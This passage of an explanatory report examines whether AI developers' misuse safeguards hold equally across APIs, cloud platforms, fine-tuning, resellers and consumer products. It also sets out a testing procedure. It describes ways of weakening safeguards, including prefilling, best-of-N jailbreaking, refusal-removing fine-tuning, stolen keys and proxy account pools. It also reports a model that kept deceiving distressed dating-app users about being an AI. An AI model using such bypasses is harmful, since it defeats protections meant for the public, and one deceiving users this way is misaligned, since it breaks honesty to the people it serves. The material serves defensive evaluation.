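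Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). The framework does list enabling fine-tuning as an example of a change that can bring an existing model back under review, but only if OpenAI decides the change is significant enough that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Reviewing the fine-tuning service is also different from testing each model that customers make with it.

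*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, approves of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". This is a serious problem for comparing surfaces, because two sets of safeguards can only be equivalent relative to some level of assurance. OpenAI may fix this in the next version of the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing one, although OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 update on September 1.

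The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, is closer to a safety-case approach. When a model reaches a capability level that could enable severe misuse, the company develops safeguards and writes a safety case, which a governance body must find adequate before general availability. This would cover a public API, but it's less clear what applies to a limited preview with a few partners, which may not count as general availability. As with OpenAI, there seems to be no separate standard for partners' platforms or customers' fine-tuned models.

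xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is more open to differences between surfaces. Its August 2025 risk framework allows for limiting a model's full functionality to trusted parties, and for different controls on consumers who use a mobile app and businesses that use an API. But a developer that plans to vary its controls needs a way to show that the variants are equally protective, and xAI's framework doesn't provide a common test for this.

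### Do the safeguards run all the time?

A company with a good policy and robust classifiers can still leave the classifiers off for some requests. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, raises this concern about the biological safeguards of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. According to the post, some companies' API safeguards seemed adequate "if enabled", but it was unclear whether they ran all the time. DeepMind had published almost no information about its safeguards, and the post describes xAI's claims as dubious.

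None of the companies replied in the comments on the post, and their documents provide only partial answers. In its 2025 report, published before the post, Anthropic mentions the consistency tests and expects that outages of the output classifiers will rarely let harmful requests be answered, but it gives no figure for how often the classifiers run on each surface. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now monitors its frontier models in "most" but not all of the settings where employees or customers use them, and in every internal setting where a model has tools. The monitoring described there is mainly for unsafe behavior by the models, so a developer could do it everywhere and still have gaps in its blocking of biological misuse.

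The contractor gap shows that the concern was justified for at least one company, although it occurred on a platform for contractors, not on the public API. To settle the question, developers would need to publish the share of requests that receive a classifier result on each type of surface. They should also disclose whether, when a classifier stops working, the software returns an error, which inconveniences customers, or lets the model answer without that safeguard.

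### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates providers, the companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, and doesn't set separate rules for each surface. Under the Act, offering a model through an API is one way of placing it on the market. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including those that arise from the model's use, so a provider can't meet this duty by protecting its own app and ignoring a cloud platform that offers the same model.

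The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, from July 2025, is more specific. Companies can sign the code voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act. The chapter requires a signatory's safeguards to be robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how the company releases and distributes the model. Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a report describing the versions of a model they offer, including how their safeguards differ. These requirements are compatible with equivalent protection, and they mean a regulator should see at least some of the evidence that the public doesn't.

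Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model.

Ordinary fine-tuning is nowhere near that level. A common estimate for the computation in training is

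operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Suppose a customer fine-tunes a 100-billion-parameter model on 250,000 tokens, which is more than enough to repeat a few dozen examples several times. This takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a third of that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The customer's run is about 20 million times too small to meet the test, but it could be enough to undo the model's refusals.

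The test measures computation, which is a poor indicator of whether safeguards still work. Customers usually won't become providers, and the original developer remains responsible for its model's risks. A developer that offers fine-tuning therefore shouldn't expect its legal duties to pass to customers.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its definition of "deploy" covers making a model available to third parties for use or modification, which would include an API, a cloud platform and a fine-tuning service. But it excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Contractor platforms and outside testing may therefore fall outside the deployment rules, although the framework must also address risks from internal use.

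The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so developers have a reason to avoid promises in it such as running classifiers on every surface. Anthropic handles these legal requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and its Transparency Hub lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the policy.

### A worked requirement for biological weapons

Suppose a model could help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Its developer might adopt the rule that no surface may make it easier for them to get sustained, detailed help than the public API does.

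The rule must set a minimum level of protection for the API itself. In Anthropic's public challenge, which used questions about chemical weapons, only four of the 339 participants who got past the first question got past all eight, and each needed at least an estimated 33 hours. The developer in this example requires that skilled red-teamers find no universal jailbreak within 30 hours. It also prepares 300 plainly harmful questions that a working classifier should always block.

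| Surface | Required protection | Evidence before launch | If a safeguard fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Classifiers on every input and output, with logs and account checks | No universal jailbreak in 30 hours; all 300 questions blocked; a classifier result for every request | Return an error |
| Cloud platform | The same classifier version and threshold | The same 300 questions, sent from an ordinary customer account; request counts from the partner's servers | Return an error, or switch to a weaker model |
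| Fine-tuning service | The same separate classifier on every fine-tuned model, plus screening of training data | The same 300 questions, sent to a test copy that no longer refuses | Suspend the fine-tuned model |
| Trusted access for a laboratory | Exemption only for the approved research; vetted people, separate keys, full logs and daily review | A written equivalence argument; fake applications; planted conversations that reviewers should catch | End the exemption and restore the API's classifiers |

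If a surface blocks all 300 questions, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of questions of this kind, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. This test doesn't measure how well the surface resists a skilled attacker. The API's red-teaming result applies to the cloud platform only if the classifier, the model and the surrounding software are all the same. If the partner has changed any of these, the red-teamers need to repeat their attacks there.

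A customer might fine-tune the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests, so the fine-tuning test uses a model that doesn't refuse them. If the test model still refused, its refusals could hide a broken classifier. The 30-hour test also has to include attempts to disguise the training data, because an attacker on this surface can change the model as well as the question.

Only the laboratory's surface relies on equivalence. Its reviewers might have to catch at least 18 of 20 planted conversations within a day, without knowing which ones are tests. The developer would have only weak evidence that it vets applicants well, because a handful of fake applications can't establish a low error rate. It can compensate by keeping the exemption narrow. For example, a group that studies influenza vaccines probably doesn't need unfiltered answers about anthrax.

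The contract with the cloud partner should give the developer the right to send test requests at any time and to learn of changes before they take effect. If the partner refuses, the developer cannot tell whether the platform meets the requirement and should offer only a weaker model there.

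## Checking direct API access

Once each surface has a written requirement, the API is a sensible place to start testing because many other surfaces send their requests through it. API callers write their own system prompt, so their requests don't include the app's rules, as in the chemistry tutor example. They can also use settings that the app doesn't have.

The caller also controls more of the conversation. Many APIs don't remember earlier exchanges, so the caller sends the whole history with each request and can make up the model's earlier answers. Newer models add options. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists system messages in the middle of a conversation and tools that the caller defines in a message. A blocking classifier has to read all of this, and a test that sends only single questions won't show whether it does.

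### Settings that affect the safeguards

Google's Gemini API lets callers adjust some of its content filters. *Safety settings* lists five categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. For each category, the caller can turn the filter off or set how likely it must be that content is unsafe before the filter blocks it. Since Gemini 2.5, these filters have been off by default because Google considers the model's own behavior safe enough for most uses. A caller who keeps the defaults therefore relies mainly on the model's trained refusals in these categories.

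Google always blocks what it calls core harms, and callers can't change this. Its example is content that endangers children, so a tester would need to send probe prompts to find out whether the fixed protections also cover biological weapons. The adjustable filters could easily miss content about biological weapons because they act on how likely content is to be unsafe, not on how severe the harm would be. For example, a dry technical answer about a pathogen might score lower than a crude insult.

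Google's cloud platform also has configurable and fixed filters. Google's *Safety and content filters* notes that the filters don't directly influence the model's behavior. A tester can therefore send the same questions with the configurable filters on and off to see how much protection they add beyond the model's trained refusals.

Another setting, called prefilling, lets the caller write the start of the model's answer. Anthropic used to recommend it for getting a particular format or keeping the model in character during role-play. Prefilling can weaken trained refusal because a model usually declines in its first few words, and the prefilled text can make it start after that point. Anthropic never supported prefilling together with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, and removed prefilling entirely with the Claude 4.6 models.

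The restriction seems to apply across platforms. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from Agno, which makes software for building agents, covers the change on Anthropic's API and on Amazon's and Google's clouds. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, cormierjohn reported the same error with Claude Opus 4.7 on a fourth platform, Databricks.

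Agno's software now avoids the error by adding a user message after the unfinished answer, so the model treats that answer as an earlier turn instead of continuing it. Someone testing the restriction should therefore send requests directly, not through a helper library that might change them. Older models may still accept prefilled answers, so the test has to cover every version on offer.

Some APIs can return token probabilities, which are the model's estimates of how likely each possible next token was. These reveal how firmly the model refuses, though they don't switch off any safeguard. If the model starts its answer with a refusal 99.9% of the time, someone who sees only the text would need about a thousand attempts, on average, to see one exception, while someone with the probabilities can read the figure from a single response. This helps attackers find wordings that weaken the refusal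 and helps testers notice when a new model version refuses less firmly. A provider can return only a few of the probabilities, or withhold them entirely on its most capable models.

When a model can search, edit files or send messages, harmful text may be in its instructions to a tool rather than in its answer, so the output classifier needs to read both. OpenAI also monitors whether agents do things their users didn't ask for. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the system can automatically stop a conversation on the Responses API only if the request uses certain methods of preserving context. Otherwise it can only send an alert. The older Chat Completions API isn't covered by this monitoring, although other safety checks apply there. Two companies using the same model can therefore have different protection because they use different interfaces. The monitoring also works after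 the fact, so an agent may have already deleted a file before the system stops it.

In batch mode, a caller submits many requests at once and collects the answers later, so the provider has to store the jobs. This helps offline monitoring. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists a 29-day retention period for batches, even for customers who otherwise have an agreement that Anthropic stores nothing. OpenAI keeps batch data until the customer deletes it. The main check is whether batch jobs pass through the same classifiers as live requests, since they may take a different route through the provider's systems.

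When an answer is streamed, part of it can reach the caller before the check is complete. The Gemini API sends an error event if it blocks an answer during streaming, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that errors can also arrive mid-stream. For users it suspects of violations, OpenAI can hold back the whole answer while it runs more checks, and the caller receives none of it if it fails.

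### Who is behind a request

Organization verification is the first of the provider's own controls. *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (Gülen, April 2025) reported that OpenAI planned to require a government-issued ID from organizations that wanted certain future models. Under the current process, described in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may check the business, a person's identity, or both. It may compare a company's details with official registration or tax records. For identity checks, it asks for an original, physical ID and sometimes a selfie.

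Each person can verify only one account or organization, which makes it harder for someone to return after a ban or spread requests over many accounts. Approval for one product or access path doesn't necessarily activate another. An organization that fails verification keeps whatever access it already had, so the developer has to make sure that the models available without verification are safe to offer to strangers.

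Even a verified company may have thousands of users whom OpenAI can't tell apart. The company can send a safety identifier for each user, which is a stable code such as a scrambled version of their email address. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them. They also don't carry over between APIs or sessions, so a company that sends them with its text requests has to send them separately for voice.

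If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it blocks that user's safety identifier and currently has no way to unblock it. This only works if the company using the API stops the person from opening a new account. A dishonest company could also invent a new identifier for every request. Safety identifiers are therefore useful for tracing misuse inside an honest company but weak protection against a company set up for misuse. Anthropic's API has user profiles, which hold information about a customer's own customers but no prompts or answers.

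### From a flagged request to a suspension

The next control is the blocking classifier, which does not always block a flagged request immediately. With GPT-5, OpenAI began sorting API requests by risk. If an organization's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails the organization a warning. If the requests continue past a time limit, usually seven days, the organization loses access to the model.

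OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards on the API depend partly on whether it stores the customer's data. Any customer can lose access if their suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the customer has an agreement that OpenAI stores nothing, OpenAI also applies measures to individual requests, which may immediately return an error. A tester with an ordinary account might therefore send one probe prompt, get an answer, and wrongly conclude that OpenAI isn't checking the traffic. OpenAI says its API safeguards also differ from those in Codex, its coding agent, so a tester can't assume that a result from one applies to the other.

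Anthropic sometimes switches models instead of returning an error. According to a June 2026 briefing from the analyst firm Forrester, *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Fable 5 could pass blocked questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. A tester has to record which model answered, because a harmless reply from Opus 4.8 would mean the safeguard had worked.

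Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send in a given time, mostly slow an attacker down. They matter for best-of-N jailbreaking, which Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes as sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. Suppose each variation has an independent 0.5% chance of success. With 300 attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. Under a limit of 60 requests a minute, an attacker could make all 300 attempts in five minutes.

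Suspension is more effective. If the provider cuts off the account after 20 failed attempts, the chance of success falls to about 10%, assuming the classifier flags every failure. But an attacker with ten accounts gets 200 attempts, which raises the chance back up to 63%. Suspension therefore depends on verification, which makes extra accounts harder to get, and on monitoring that can detect when several accounts belong to the same person.

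Under OpenAI's biology rules, risky requests can usually continue for seven days before the organization loses access. In its cybersecurity rules, seven days seems to be how long a restriction lasts, since customers can appeal to get access back sooner. The week's warning in biology is fair to a legitimate laboratory, but it also alerts attackers, who can then change accounts. The API's responses during that week therefore matter a lot.

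### What a provider can find only by keeping data

Many businesses have a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers after the request is complete. Blocking classifiers can still work, but most of the data that offline monitoring would use is unavailable.

The agreements have exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results from its safety classifiers, and if its systems flag a conversation, it may keep the text for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for human review. However, these exceptions depend on an automated system detecting something in a single exchange. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) that its existing safety systems for ZDR customers evaluated each interaction individually.

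A provider that judges each question alone misses the evidence that builds up across a user's questions. Suppose one user in 10,000 is working on a weapon, and a particular user asks questions that are each 1.2 times as likely to come from someone working on a weapon as from an ordinary researcher. One such question is very weak evidence. Forty of them, if they were independent, would multiply the odds that this user is working on a weapon by 1.2⁴⁰, or about 1,500, and raise the probability to about 13%, which is enough to justify a closer look. Real questions from one person aren't independent, so the true increase would be smaller.

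On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of conversations with Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models with similar capabilities, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic gave best-of-N jailbreaking, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that becomes visible only across many requests. Its staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them, for instance when an automated system has flagged something, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access.

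Thirty days is short for the slowest misuse. If the user in the example spread the 40 questions evenly over four months, any 30-day window would contain about ten of them, and the odds would rise only sixfold. A provider could reduce this problem by keeping a running risk score for each account after deleting the text.

### The privacy objection and the compromises

The new rule overrode existing ZDR agreements, and customers objected. Laws or contracts restrict how banks, hospitals and law firms share the information they hold. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that even adding another company that holds the data can mean notifying every client and changing contracts. Many of these customers also wanted their own staff to review any flagged material, since some of it is legally privileged.

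OpenAI's answer was Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule. The customer stores the conversations, and automated systems look for patterns across them. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of each alert. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and let eligible customers use Fable models under zero data retention (ZDR) until the system was ready.

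In November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gave 30 days as the default minimum for data retention. Some press coverage, including CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, made the exception sound like a complete end to the requirement. The exception is temporary, covers eligible customers' internal business applications, leaves the real-time classifiers on, and excludes Mythos models.

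The main arrangements now give reviewers quite different amounts to work with:

| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | Who or what can review them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | With OpenAI, usually for up to 30 days | OpenAI's software and staff |
| OpenAI, ZDR | Not stored, with some exceptions | Software, one interaction at a time |
| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | Software, across interactions; the customer's staff |
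| OpenAI, Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if a classifier flags them | OpenAI's software and staff |
| Anthropic, most capable models | With Anthropic or the cloud provider, for at least 30 days | Software; approved staff in limited cases |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud, if it chooses | Software, across sessions; the customer's staff |

OpenAI can impose Safety Retention on a particular customer, after written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. This reserve power is useful, but OpenAI needs some reason to suspect the customer before it can use it.

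Customer-held data works well when the customer is honest and the danger comes from an employee or a thief. It works less well when the customer is misusing the model, because Anthropic's system sends flags directly to the customer's own people. OpenAI at least gets a signal it can act on, while it is unclear from Anthropic's announcement how much Anthropic learns. Under both designs, misuse may also be harder to detect when someone spreads a project over several companies' accounts, since each company holds only its own part of the data. The checks on who qualifies for these arrangements therefore need to be strict.

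### Storm-2139 and stolen keys

Checks on customers aren't enough, because other people can steal and use their API keys. In the best-documented case, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using its customers' keys to generate illicit content through the Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, the thieves had collected the keys from public websites. Microsoft sued ten people that December.

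Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and names four alleged developers of its tools, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft alleges that members used the stolen credentials to enter customers' accounts and altered what the services could do. They then allegedly sold the access to others, with instructions for making harmful content, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's amended complaint alleges that one defendant controlled stolen Azure keys and other customer login information. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Microsoft had also identified two members in the United States but did not name them.

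A court order let Microsoft seize a website the group used, according to the security company Anvilogic. The case rests on Microsoft's allegations and concerns images, so it is weak evidence about how someone would seek help with a biological weapon. It does show that stolen access had buyers, so a person who wanted to misuse a model didn't have to steal a key.

An API key identifies the customer who pays for it, so anyone who steals it gets that customer's access, including their verified status and any exemptions and privacy settings. Suspending the account would also cut off the customer. Anthropic cites the theft of business customers' credentials as one reason it monitors traffic over time, since a thief's requests may stand out only when compared with the customer's usual ones.

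Restricting where an API key works can also help. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI has customers list the network addresses their requests will come from. Someone who stole the key would then also need access to the customer's network.

### An ordered check of an API

The tester should agree on these steps with the provider beforehand, since several of them imitate misuse and could get the account suspended. It's best to use a separate organization with no exemptions and to send requests directly to the API.

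1. Write down the exact model, interface, project and retention setting for every test. The check has already failed if nobody can tell which retention setting applies, or if the test account turns out to have an exemption.

2. Request a restricted model from an account without approval, and a model that requires retention from a workspace under ZDR. Both requests should return an error. On Anthropic's API, the error for the second tells the caller to enable retention. An ordinary answer means that the access rule isn't working, unless Anthropic has granted that customer an exception.

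3. Send the probe prompts with no system prompt. A sign of failure is an answer to a question that the app blocks. If the provider acts on repeated requests, ask it to confirm that it flagged each one.

4. Set every adjustable filter to its loosest level and repeat the test. Failure is an answer to a probe prompt that the provider's fixed protections should stop.

5. Try prefilled answers and token probabilities on each model version where the provider claims to have restricted them. Failure may appear only on an older model, so one rejected request isn't enough.

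6. Repeat the probe prompts in streaming and batch modes, and in conversations where the model uses tools. Signs of failure include text that keeps arriving after a block, a batch that returns answers the live API refused, and harmful content in the instructions to a tool.

7. Create two test users with different safety identifiers and have only one send prohibited requests. If both lose access, the provider can't separate them. If neither does after the stated threshold, enforcement isn't working. The blocked user should also stay blocked on the provider's other interfaces when the company sends the same identifier there.

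8. Spread a planted project over several days and sessions, using questions that look harmless one at a time. Repeat it under each retention arrangement that the provider offers. Failure is silence, or an alert that reaches only the person who sent the questions.

9. Use a test key from an unfamiliar network, then revoke it. The check fails if a key restricted to certain addresses works elsewhere, if unusual use raises no alarm, or if the key still gets answers after the provider has confirmed that it is no longer valid.

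## Checking cloud platforms and third-party applications

Many people reach a model only through a company other than its developer. These companies fall into three groups. A cloud host, such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, offers the model to its own customers, usually on its own servers. A reseller or proxy collects requests from many people and passes them on through accounts it controls, with or without the developer's permission. A downstream developer builds a product, such as a talking toy, on the model, and its users may not know which model they are talking to.

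A request can also pass through several of these companies. For example, a toymaker might buy access from a reseller that has an account with a cloud host. Someone checking the chain should ask four questions about each company in it:

| Question | Cloud host | Reseller or proxy | Downstream product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the blocking classifiers? | The host, the model's developer or both | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model; the product may add its own filters |
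| Who holds the logs? | The host or the model's developer, if anyone | The reseller, and perhaps whoever runs the model | The company behind the product, and perhaps whoever runs the model |
| Who can identify the end user? | The host's customer; the host may know only the customer | At best, the reseller | At best, the downstream developer |
| Who can cut that user off? | The customer; the host can close the customer's account | The reseller; the provider can close the accounts it detects | The downstream developer; the provider needs an identifier for each user |

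Classifiers can still work when a request passes through a long chain of companies, because every request ends up on a server that runs the model. Account enforcement is often harder to maintain, because whoever runs the classifiers may know only the last company in the chain.

### What to ask a cloud host

The answers can differ between two models on the same platform, so a tester has to ask about each model separately. For example, Microsoft staff review some flagged content from OpenAI's models on Azure, while either Anthropic or the cloud provider may hold the stored conversations with Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic's documentation on partners' safeguards is confidential, so a customer mostly has to rely on the contract.

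Probe prompts from an ordinary customer account will show whether something on the platform blocks harmful requests, but not whose classifier blocked them, who receives the alert, or who has to act on it. The tester needs those answers in writing. If alerts go only to the host, the developer can't connect them with the same person's activity on its own API. If they go only to the developer, it may have to ask the host to close the account.

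Updates are another likely source of differences. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic planned to restore the model on its own channels on July 1, and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible". Restoring it on each cloud was a separate job, though there is no evidence that any of them ran the old classifier afterward. After an update like this, a tester should send the newly blocked requests to every platform and, as on the API, record which model answers.

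### Why everyone lost access to Fable 5

The same episode shows that a developer that doesn't know enough about its users may have to cut off all of them. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US government applied export controls to both models. Anthropic had to block foreign nationals, both inside and outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

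The order came after the government learned of the Amazon researchers' findings, not because Anthropic couldn't identify users. But because it couldn't, a restriction on some users became a suspension for all of them. Ordinary business verification would not have solved this, because confirming that a company is real doesn't reveal the nationality of its employees, let alone its customers. On a cloud platform or in a downstream product, Anthropic would have depended on other companies for this information, and many of them probably didn't have it either.

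Only a small number of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, and some of them regained access sooner, when the government approved it for a set of US organizations on June 26. It may have helped that Anthropic knew who these organizations were, although the company doesn't give the reason for the approval.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Such controls would make a future order easier to comply with but would reduce users' privacy somewhat. They would do little to prevent misuse by citizens or the use of someone else's account.

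### Proxies that hide the user

Reselling access to AI models has become a large business. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes proxy services that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or use stolen API keys. They sell access to people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, such as China. Some of their customers are AI companies that use Claude's answers for distillation on a huge scale.

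Anthropic has reported campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February 2026. These are the figures for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Accounts involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one proxy network |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given |
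| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |

The attributions are Anthropic's own. It expresses high confidence in them, but it competes with these companies, and outsiders can't examine the account records.

Limits on individual accounts are a weak defense against this. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 860 per account, which a busy software company could easily match. Moonshot's traffic would have been even harder to spot. Over ten days, it forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude. If it spread them evenly over the 5,380 accounts, each account sent fewer than six a day.

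Those customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. DeepSeek also forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, according to Anthropic. These customers got answers from Claude on a surface that Anthropic had never approved, and their data went to a company they had no dealings with. One of them, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person. Anthropic could read this customer's activity, but the account belonged to somebody else.

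A pooled account also makes it harder to notice a dangerous user by the pattern of their questions. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of the messages from someone working on a weapon and 1% of those from ordinary researchers. With an account of their own, the first person would stand out. If they share a reseller's account with eleven ordinary researchers who each send as many messages, the flagged share for the whole account is

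(10% + 11 × 1%) / 12 = 1.75%

This is close enough to the ordinary rate that a reviewer might not look further. Anthropic found a real account like this, in which a reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In about an hour, one of them had Claude Opus 5 draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block it, because the work was about weakening a virus and had legitimate uses. Whether to allow such a request depends largely on who is asking, and the reseller had removed that information.

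Bans are less effective against a pool of accounts than against a single customer. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic therefore tries to link accounts to the organization behind them, using metadata and signs of unusual activity, and ban them together. It can also require identity checks when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country. These checks make each new account more expensive, though a proxy that already uses false identities will probably look for ways to pass them.

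Developers can also make the answers less useful for training, which works even when they don't know who is asking. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from changing the earlier parts of a conversation that led to the reasoning, which is a common way to get the model to reveal it.

Stronger safeguards on one model can push misuse elsewhere. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its staff considered them less protected. This is the best direct evidence so far that determined users compare surfaces and choose the least protected. A model trained on Claude's answers is also another surface, because it can gain dangerous skills without any of Claude's safeguards.

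A developer can test its detection by running a small proxy. Ten staff members could send unrelated work through one test account, while one of them works on a planted harmful project. The test should measure how long the monitoring team takes to notice that several people are sharing the account, and whether the team can separate the planted project from the rest.

### Dating apps that hid the AI

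Some products combine a proxy with a downstream application. Anthropic found that an app studio in China, which got most of its access to Claude through resellers, had used the model to build more than 20 dating apps and to play the people in them. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. The studio advertised the service as fully human and hired real people for video calls so that suspicious users would see a face.

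Someone who opens Claude's own app knows they are talking to an AI. The studio removed this protection by instructing the model, in its system prompt, never to disclose that it was automated. Claude's training did not make up for this. In effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, the model stayed in character, even in some where people revealed a serious illness or acute distress. In a few cases, the model mentioned the harm in its written reasoning but kept up the act in its reply.

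A classifier that judges one exchange at a time would have had trouble here too. The system prompt looked like that of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and neither the false advertising nor the charges for messages appeared in any single conversation. A check of this surface therefore has to include the finished product. A tester who installs the app, reads its advertising and asks whether the other person is human can learn things that the model's developer can't see in its traffic. The studio anticipated some checks of this kind, and its apps could change their behavior during app store reviews and hide the links to outside payment services.

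### The Kumma teddy bear

The studio meant to deceive people, but a downstream product can also lack protections because its maker did too little. Kumma is a $99 talking teddy bear from FoloToy, a company in Singapore. By default, it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and owners could choose other models on a website.

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested Kumma and three other AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund. One of the others could not stay connected to the internet, so the testers questioned the remaining three toys about dangerous household objects and mature topics (sex, drugs and violence). They raised the mature topics first in brief exchanges, then in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

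Running on GPT-4o, Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, though it sometimes also recommended asking an adult. In brief exchanges on mature topics, it tended to give a little information and change the subject. In longer ones, it discussed sexually explicit topics in detail and brought up others that the testers had not mentioned. When the testers switched Kumma to a model from the French company Mistral, the toy explained step by step how to light a match.

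The testers were adults who sometimes pressed the toy hard with their questions, and they acknowledged that a child was unlikely to ask the same things. They presented their results as a sample, so they don't show how often Kumma failed. The testers also didn't report having the same conversations in ChatGPT for comparison. OpenAI had admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so the model was probably part of the problem. But the teddy bear was open to children under 13, who were not allowed to use ChatGPT.

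The other toys suggest that a product's design matters. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's chatbot, kept to clear limits even in long conversations. Miko 3, a small robot, retained little of what the testers had said a few prompts earlier, which made it harder to lead gradually towards a forbidden topic. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, but has not made clear whether the rocket also runs on an OpenAI model. If it does, its better results would have to come largely from Curio's own work.

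### What happened after OpenAI suspended FoloToy

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of PIRG's report. According to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI said that its rules against exploiting, endangering or sexualizing minors "apply to every developer using our API". OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) lists the advice on lighting matches among the findings that led up to the suspension. However, that advice came from Mistral's model, and OpenAI's suspension could not affect the other models FoloToy offered.

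FoloToy took Kumma and its other AI toys off its website and announced a safety audit, then put them back on sale before the end of November 2025. *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?* (Bacon, 2025) quotes the company's claim of "rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement of our safety modules", which took about a week. The process seems to have helped, since PIRG retested Kumma that December and found that the toy no longer taught children to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes, as *Ars Technica* reported in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

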